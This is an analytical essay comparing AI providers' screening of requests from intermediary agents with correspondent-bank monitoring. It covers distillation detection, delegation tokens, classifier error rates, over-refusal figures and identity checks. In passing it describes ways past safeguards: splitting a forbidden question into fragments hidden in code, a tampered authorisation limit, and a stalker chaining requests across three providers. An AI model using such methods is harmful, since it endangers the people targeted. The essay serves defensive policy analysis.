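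But how precisely the string identifies a user depends on the company that created it. If the procurement company assigns one identifier to the bakery owner's assistant, and thousands of other people use the same assistant, they will all share that identifier. A bank has the same difficulty when a nested bank appears in its records as a single customer. Even a separate identifier for the bakery owner would work like a respondent bank's internal customer number. The research company could use it to recognise her next request, but only the company that issued it could identify her.

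### Finding patterns in conversations

Providers can also look for patterns across accounts. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has a system called Clio that summarises how people use its AI without analysts having to read individual conversations. *CLIOPATRA*, a study of Clio's privacy protections, describes the main steps (*CLIOPATRA* (2026) leaves out a further one that arranges the results into a hierarchy):

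1. A language model extracts features from each conversation, such as what the user asked for, with instructions to leave out personal information.
2. Software groups similar conversations into clusters.
3. The system removes clusters with few conversations or users, for instance fewer than 50 conversations, and summarises the rest.
4. Another language model rates each summary for privacy from 1 to 5, where 1 means that it contains direct identifiers such as names.

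If hundreds of accounts suddenly began asking for the same unusual kind of work, a system like Clio could show an analyst the pattern even if nobody had written a rule for it. Clio removes small clusters to protect privacy, but this also removes anything that only a few people are doing, so it is better suited to finding widespread patterns than a single dangerous request.

The protection is also imperfect. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the system, acknowledges that personal information could get through several safeguards if they fail in related ways, and that a summary might expose something sensitive about a community without identifying any individual. Anthropic regularly audits the safeguards because of these risks.

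### 24,000 accounts and three laboratories

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) gives the most detailed public example of a provider finding the parties behind its intermediaries. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. AI companies routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms do not allow competitors to distill Claude.

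Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities in this way. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the companies reached it through services that resell access to AI models. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. The resellers were closer to undisclosed nested banks than to respondents, because Anthropic had never agreed to serve customers through them.

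| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Abilities it sought | What linked the activity to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive queries | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, data analysis, operating computers, interpreting images | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
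| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using and coordinating tools | Metadata, technical infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

The more than 16 million exchanges average roughly 670 per account. Anthropic does not give the period, and some accounts were surely much busier than others, but 670 exchanges over a few months would be normal for a software developer. The requests could also look innocent. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, which thousands of honest customers might write.

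Anthropic recognised the campaigns by looking at many accounts together. Hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of the same prompt tens of thousands of times, all focused on one narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts had identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

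Anthropic could tell from the volume and repetition of the requests that something was wrong, but not who was responsible. To find that out, it used internet addresses and other technical data sent with the requests, and information from other companies that had seen the same activity on their platforms. Danske Bank's correspondent banks did not get this far by examining payments and asking the Estonian branch about them.

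The account comes only from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies and uses the case to argue for American restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic does not say how many honest customers its systems flagged or how many similar campaigns they missed. Copying a model's abilities takes a huge number of exchanges, so it is one of the easier kinds of misuse to find by volume.

Anthropic responded with more monitoring, including software that recognises patterns typical of distillation and tools that detect coordination among large numbers of accounts. It began sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and started work on product and model changes to make copied answers less useful for training. Although its monitoring had succeeded, Anthropic still wanted to know more about customers before admitting them, so it tightened identity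 checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

### What a baseline for an intermediary agent might look like

The research company could go further and keep an expected activity profile for the procurement agent, as a correspondent does for a respondent. Suppose the procurement agent has been a customer for a year. The profile and the figures for one Tuesday might be:

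| | Expected on a weekday | This Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Request volume | 3,000 tasks, with a standard deviation of 250 | 3,060 tasks |
| Task types | Financial checks and price comparisons, with about 5 searches for private individuals | 90 searches for private individuals |
| Tools | Business registers and web search, with the address database used about 5 times | Address database used 90 times |
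| Destinations | Results go to the procurement company | 85 results due to go to a web address it has never used before |

Under A2A, the caller describes the work and the receiving agent chooses the tools, so the research company counts the tools that the tasks needed. The destinations are web addresses that callers can include in their requests to receive updates and results.

The total is only about a quarter of a standard deviation above average and would not raise an alert, but the other rows would. The system might report that searches for private individuals had risen to 18 times their usual number, and that 85 of the 90 results were going to a new destination.

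A reviewer would still not know why someone wanted the addresses. The procurement company might have a new client, such as a law firm tracing the heirs to an estate, or someone might be collecting the home addresses of people they want to harass. An end-user identifier would at least show whether the 85 tasks came from one user. The research company could also pause the unfinished tasks and ask the procurement agent to say who wanted the addresses.

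No AI company appears to have published a profile like this for an intermediary agent. Published safeguards rely on thresholds for accounts and users and on searches for particular kinds of abuse.

### Proposals for passing authority along the chain

Account monitoring, end-user identifiers and Clio already exist. So far, there are mostly just proposals for credentials that would let the research agent identify whose authority it is acting on after two other companies' agents have handled the task.

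The usual starting point is OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give one application limited access to their account with another. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards for agents, explains that OAuth fits agents badly because it is designed for a person who is present to consent and an application that connects to a single service. Agents often act long after the person has left, and call several services in turn. In these cases, developers tend to let the agent reuse the person's own token, which makes its actions look like the person's, or give it a broad API key that is not tied to anyone. Token exchange can replace the reused token with one that records that the agent is acting on the person's behalf.

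*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a more explicit version. The person logs in with an identity provider (the kind of service behind a "log in with" button), registers the agent there, and gives it a delegation token for certain tasks. A company that receives the token can ask the identity provider to verify both the person and the delegation. The bakery owner's token could show that she had authorised her assistant to investigate suppliers, but the two later agents would also need a reliable way to pass on that proof.

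Several groups have addressed how to identify AI agents and the users behind them. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, announced a long paper on the problem in *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025). *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, describes agents that act for a user "whose identity and intent are carried into the workflow". *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, would preserve the user's details for access decisions and later audits. Anyone can submit such a draft, and submission does not make it a standard. As recently as September, another draft, IETF's *A2A Trust* (2026), noted that when one agent creates a second, no current standard lets a service verify where the second agent came from.

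*AIP* would use a chain of tokens, in which each agent adds a link and can narrow the authority it received but not widen it. The procurement agent could let another agent check the mills' finances without letting it place an order. The proposal's own survey of earlier work found no implemented protocol with all the features it lists as necessary.

Some pieces already work within a single product. Solace's *Agent-to-Agent Protocol* describes software that sends an end-user identifier and a signed token for each task alongside the A2A message. This is one supplier's addition, so agents elsewhere could not interpret it. AGNTCY's tools can enforce standing authority, meaning what an agent may do in general, but authority tied to one task is still in development. AGNTCY also lists three parts of a full approval process that do not exist yet.

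Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems*, built and tested a prototype for a chain of four parties. A client asks for a medical bill to be reimbursed, and the request passes through a patient's agent and a hospital's agent to an insurer's agent. Each sender signs its own request. A separate record carries the original authorisation along the whole chain, including the treatment, the beneficiary and the maximum amount. The insurer's agent can therefore check separately who sent the request and what the patient's agent authorised.

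The prototype accepted all 400 legitimate requests in repeated tests and rejected 14 of 15 kinds of tampering. In an isolated test, it failed to catch an intermediary whose permissions had grown, because the software checked the order of the agents but did not compare their permissions. The checks took about 5 milliseconds, which would hardly slow an agent down. However, the experiment used invented data on one computer, with a fixed chain that every participant knew in advance.

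A second experiment by Donno and colleagues exposed a more serious weakness. All the agents that handled the authorisation record protected it with the same secret key. A dishonest hospital agent used that key to raise the maximum from €120 to €9,000, and the insurer's agent accepted the change. The insurer's agent could verify that the record came from someone who held the key, but not that it still matched what the patient's agent had authorised. To fix this, the patient's agent could sign the limit with a key that nobody else has, so that later agents could pass the limit on or reduce it but not raise it. The companies in the chain would then have to agree on how to issue, check and cancel those keys.

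## Where the comparison with banking holds and where it fails

Until agents can reliably pass proof of authority along a chain, a company that runs a receiving agent has to judge many requests the way a correspondent bank judges payments, by what arrives and which intermediary sent it. The company has some tools that banks lack, but it is probably looking for something much rarer than what banks look for.

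### Ten million requests

Suppose an AI service receives ten million requests in a month, and one in 100,000 is harmful. Its screening software flags 90% of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the legitimate ones. These numbers are invented, like those in the earlier example of a bank with one million payments.

| | Harmful | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 10,000 | 10,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,910 |
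| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,090 alerts are correct, a precision of 0.9%, compared with 3.85% for the bank. Yet the software is far better than the bank's monitoring at distinguishing bad cases from legitimate ones. A harmful request is 900 times as likely to raise an alert as a legitimate request, while an illicit payment was 40 times as likely to raise one as a legitimate payment. The bank's precision was higher only because illicit payments in that example were 100 times as common as harmful requests are here.

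For half the alerts to be correct, the software could flag at most about one legitimate request in 111,000. The real base rate is unknown and surely varies with the type of harm. People probably ask for help with scams far more often than for help with biological weapons, so one service could need very different thresholds for the two.

### What the published error rates measure

AI companies have published some real error rates, and the best figure for everyday use comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested software that looks for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The software flagged 0.05% of queries in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting in December 2025. An earlier version had flagged 0.38%.

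Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the research, describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the researchers define it as refusals as a share of all queries. The figure therefore shows that the software rarely interrupts users, but its precision remains unknown. In the example, flagging 0.05% of ten million requests would produce 5,000 alerts. Even if these included all 100 harmful requests, the precision would be only 2%.

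A low average rate of false alarms can also hide a much higher rate for specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of the software wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder one. If one in 1,000 of the ten million requests were like the GPQA questions, those 10,000 requests would produce about 2,600 false alarms. The researchers found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes without becoming easier to trick.

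Detection rates come from test sets, because a company knows which requests are harmful only if someone has labelled them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives results for software that monitors conversations about biology and cybersecurity. For its later model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. *BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often Claude models refused to engage with biological sequences, some of them from toxins.

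| System | Tested on | Harmful cases caught or refused | Legitimate cases refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 monitor (OpenAI) | Deliberately difficult conversations | 94.8% in biology, 80.6% in cybersecurity | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards (OpenAI) | SecureBio's biology requests | 66.2% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards (OpenAI) | SecureBio's biology requests | 82.9% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (*BioFirewall*) | Toxin and benign sequences | 76.4% | 6.6% |
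| Claude Sonnet 5 (*BioFirewall*) | Toxin and benign sequences | 82.8% | 37.6% |

GPT-6 Astra caught more of the harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol but refused nearly five times as many legitimate ones. A refusal from Sonnet 5 is weak evidence that a request is harmful, since it was only 2.2 times as likely to refuse a toxin as a harmless sequence. None of these rates applies directly to ordinary traffic, because most people never ask an AI about toxins. If a service wrongly refused 4.7% of ten million requests, it would turn away about 470,000.

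The results also depend on what the testers count as an alert. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined software that looks for malicious instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads. In a single test run, the software had a detection rate of 94.77% and a false-positive rate of 11.70% when every case it referred to a human reviewer counted as an alert. Without those referrals, the rates were 0.80% and 1.51%. The software referred 68.5% of all traffic, and these referrals accounted for nearly all of the higher detection rate.

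Fixed tests can overstate detection too, because real attackers change their wording until something works. The UK government's AI Security Institute found general methods of getting past GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of its testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the monitoring software's reasoning, which real attackers cannot. OpenAI worked to block the reported methods, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

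### Weaknesses that carry over from banking

An intermediary agent can give misleading explanations for its traffic, as Danske Bank's Estonian branch did. If the research company from the previous section asks why someone wants 85 home addresses, the procurement agent can reply that a law firm is tracing heirs, whether or not this is true.

An AI model may be easier to satisfy than a compliance officer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that the model accepts claims of authorisation it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 does. A company that lets its agent ask the questions should therefore probably not let it also judge the answers.

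Each receiving agent also sees only its own part of the work, just as each correspondent bank sees only the payments sent through it. Suppose a stalker asks one company's agent for a woman's address and a second company's agent to summarise the running routes she posts online. He then asks a third company's agent to pose as a courier and ask her employer in writing when she is at work. Each company sees a fairly ordinary request. OpenAI warns of the same problem in cybersecurity, where a user can combine permissible steps from several accounts and products into something harmful.

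Screening software has become better at catching this within one conversation. Some attackers split a forbidden question into pieces, hide them in a computer program and ask the model to put them together. Cunningham and colleagues found that software that read the request and the answer together let through fewer than half as many serious attacks per attempt as software that read them separately. But the stalker's three requests are in separate conversations with different companies.

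A blocked user can also go to another provider, as Danske Bank did when it moved its payments to a new correspondent. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, to find software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a reason to stress this, because the American government had restricted Fable 5 over the Amazon researchers' report. Still, if Anthropic's comparison of the models is right, blocking these requests on Fable 5 alone would barely have slowed an attacker.

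A refusal achieves more when no other provider offers the same ability. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon help they could not find anywhere else. A user refused in such a case may have no other company to ask, at least until competitors catch up.

### What a receiving agent can do and a bank cannot

A correspondent bank that sees "timber" in a payment message has to ask for the invoice to learn more, but an agent that receives a request has to know what the task is to do it. The company can therefore set rules based on the work itself. Fable 5.1's safeguards let it look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software, but not in compiled programs, the form in which users receive it. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software and attackers often don't, so the type of file is some evidence of who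 is asking. The rule still blocks some honest researchers who have only the compiled program.

The company can also stop a task before it does any harm, whereas a correspondent bank would usually be too late. OpenAI's software can pause an answer partway through if the model's internal activity suggests that harmful content is coming, then resume or block it after a second check.

Software can run second checks on far more requests than human reviewers can. In Anthropic's system, a very simple classifier reads the model's internal activity and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a more capable one. In the example, that would be 550,000 requests a month, which no compliance department could read. The two classifiers' scores also resemble each other less than those of two ordinary text classifiers, so the second check adds more evidence than another reading of the same text would, and much more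 than a correspondent bank gains by rereading a payment message.

The receiving agent can do a safer version of a task instead of refusing it, an option the New York bank does not have with a $40,000 payment. The agent can answer the question about the mills' finances but leave out the directors' home addresses, or do the work without access to the address database. When Fable's safeguards flag a request, Anthropic often passes it to a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer.

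### What payments have and requests lack

If launderers want to move $6 million through the Lima bank, the amounts in the messages must add up to $6 million, however many payers they use. Requests have no comparable quantity to add up. An attacker may need only one answer, which he can copy any number of times without the provider seeing it.

The meaning of a request can also depend on facts outside it. A security tester hired to break into a company's network may ask for the same help as a criminal. Anthropic writes that the two are separated by context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". Biology has the same problem. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A poisoner might want the same information. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), sophisticated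 attackers know this and disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

The peso broker's payment to a real exporter poses the same difficulty, but such cases may make up a larger share of the problem in screening AI agents' requests. A bank can hope that better data will reveal some difference between the broker and an honest importer. But if the tester and the burglar type the same words, analyzing those words more closely will not tell them apart.

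New identities are also easier to create online. A launderer whose company attracts attention has to set up another one and get a bank to accept it, which takes time and leaves records. An account with an online service may need only an email address and a payment card. Closing any one of the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's distillation case would have achieved little. A rule that flags unusual behaviour by one user also works poorly when that user can open several new accounts within hours.

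### Who has to answer, and to whom

A supervisor checks that a respondent bank meets its duties, and the bank can lose its licence if it doesn't. The companies behind intermediary agents generally have no such supervisor or licence, and no legal duty to identify their users or answer questions about them, unless they work in a regulated industry. The research company can require answers in its contract with the procurement company, but no outside inspector will check whether they are true.

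By 2026, AI developers had some legal duties to report, but mostly about serious incidents rather than suspicious customers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the EU's AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. American law also requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse. This duty is closer to a bank's duty to file suspicious activity reports because one user's actions trigger it, but it covers only that crime.

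Much of the other sharing is voluntary. When the American government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, Anthropic promised to notify relevant officials of significant misuse patterns and of serious ways around its safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, states that the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, agreed in 2025 to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities.

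These arrangements could help detect the stalker who splits three requests among three companies, but only if all three take part and each already finds its own piece suspicious. A small research company may not belong to any such group. Companies that share voluntarily face no penalty for failing to report, so they have less reason than banks to report thousands of innocent users just to protect themselves. But they can also keep quiet about a case that would embarrass them or lose them a customer.

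### Can monitoring replace identity?

The best argument that AI companies can screen requests without knowing who sends them starts with requests that nobody should make. A company can refuse to give instructions for a nerve agent without knowing who asked, and a verified name would not make the answer any safer. Some criminals also pass identity checks. Screening the content spares millions of honest users from handing over identity documents, which may leak and which some people do not have.

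Supporters of this view can also cite FATF, which does not require a correspondent bank to identify the respondent's customers as long as it knows the respondent and monitors the payments. An AI company sees much more of each request than a correspondent sees of a payment, and it can act sooner. If Anthropic's figure is typical, screening for the most dangerous weapons interrupts only about one query in 2,000. When the company needs to know who is responsible, it can sometimes identify them from the traffic, as Anthropic did when it traced fraudulent accounts to three laboratories.

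FATF excused the correspondent bank from repeating a check that the respondent bank was legally bound to make, but it never allowed monitoring to replace identification. When a request has passed through an assistant and a procurement agent, perhaps nobody has checked who the bakery owner is, and an investigator may have no customer file to open if something goes wrong. In that case, monitoring can block a request, but the person who made it loses only an account.

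On this view, better classifiers will not solve the problem, since the text of a dual-use request (one with both harmless and harmful applications) may not reveal its purpose. The AI companies' conduct supports this. Anthropic planned to block penetration testing, in which people are hired to break into systems, on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". OpenAI offers vetted cybersecurity professionals a version of its safeguards called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved writing a demonstration exploit under the standard safeguards, and 92% under Daybreak Blue. The model had the same abilities in both cases, but OpenAI let it do more for people it had checked.

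Some rules also depend on identity by definition. On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. No classifier could have helped, because people of any nationality can ask the same question about tax law.

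The disagreement arises partly because the two sides have different requests in mind. For the few tasks that are dangerous whoever asks, screening the content can be largely sufficient. For dual-use tasks, the evidence favours checking identity, since even companies with some of the best classifiers want to know who is asking before they allow the riskiest work. A verified professional can still misuse the access or lose control of the account, so OpenAI continues to monitor vetted users.

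### What each response costs honest users

A company that cannot identify the upstream principal can still rate the intermediary's risk. OpenAI already applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it considers higher-risk. With the error rates from the example, an ordinary intermediary that sends 100,000 requests would raise about 101 alerts. If 1,000 of those requests were harmful, it would raise about 1,000 alerts, which would be easy to notice. But an intermediary with 20 harmful requests, 20 times the normal rate, would raise about 118, which is less than two standard deviations above the average and could easily be chance.

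Rating an intermediary therefore works much better when abuse is widespread among its users than when only a few of them are dangerous. It also harms the honest users of a badly rated platform. New and small platforms suffer too if the company treats a short record as a bad one, much as de-risking hurts small banks.

Narrow limits on unidentified requests disrupt less ordinary work than broad ones. In the earlier profile of the procurement agent, about five of its 3,000 daily tasks needed the address database. If the research company closed that database to unidentified requesters, it would affect about one task in 600 on a normal day and would have stopped all 90 address searches on the suspicious Tuesday.

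Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a broad limit that blocked almost all biology questions, including everyday ones about symptoms and laboratory results, and sent them to a weaker model. An update in August 2026 reduced these diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests, but the company acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. Organisations doing this work can apply for Mythos, the version with looser safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Getting approved takes time and paperwork, and an independent researcher with no institution behind them may find this harder than a drug company does.

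The value of asking for more information depends on whether the company can check the answer. Suppose the service questions everyone behind its 10,090 alerts. Honest users give a satisfactory answer 95% of the time, and harmful users, who only have to invent a story, do so 90% of the time. The service would then stop 9 harmful requests and 500 legitimate ones. If it instead asks for proof that is difficult to fake, such as a signed authorisation from the client whose network the user wants to test, perhaps only 20% of the harmful users succeed. It would then stop 72 harmful requests, and still 500 legitimate ones if honest users can produce the proof as easily as they could answer the question.

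They often could not, at least for now, because few clients issue such authorisations in a form software can verify. An agent working overnight may also have to wait until morning for its user to reply, and some honest users will object to explaining a medical or legal question to a company they have never heard of.

In the example, refusing every flagged request would stop 90 harmful requests and 10,000 legitimate ones, or about 111 legitimate for each harmful one. If a wrongful refusal costs a user $10 in lost time, refusing is worthwhile only if stopping a harmful request prevents more than about $1,110 of harm on average. Refusing to help with a biological weapon easily prevents that much, even if the attacker has some chance of finding the same help elsewhere, but refusing to write a slightly dishonest advertisement does not. Honest users also lose less from a refusal if they can get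 help elsewhere. For example, when OpenAI tightened GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards to block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity, it let users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry blocked requests on a less capable model.
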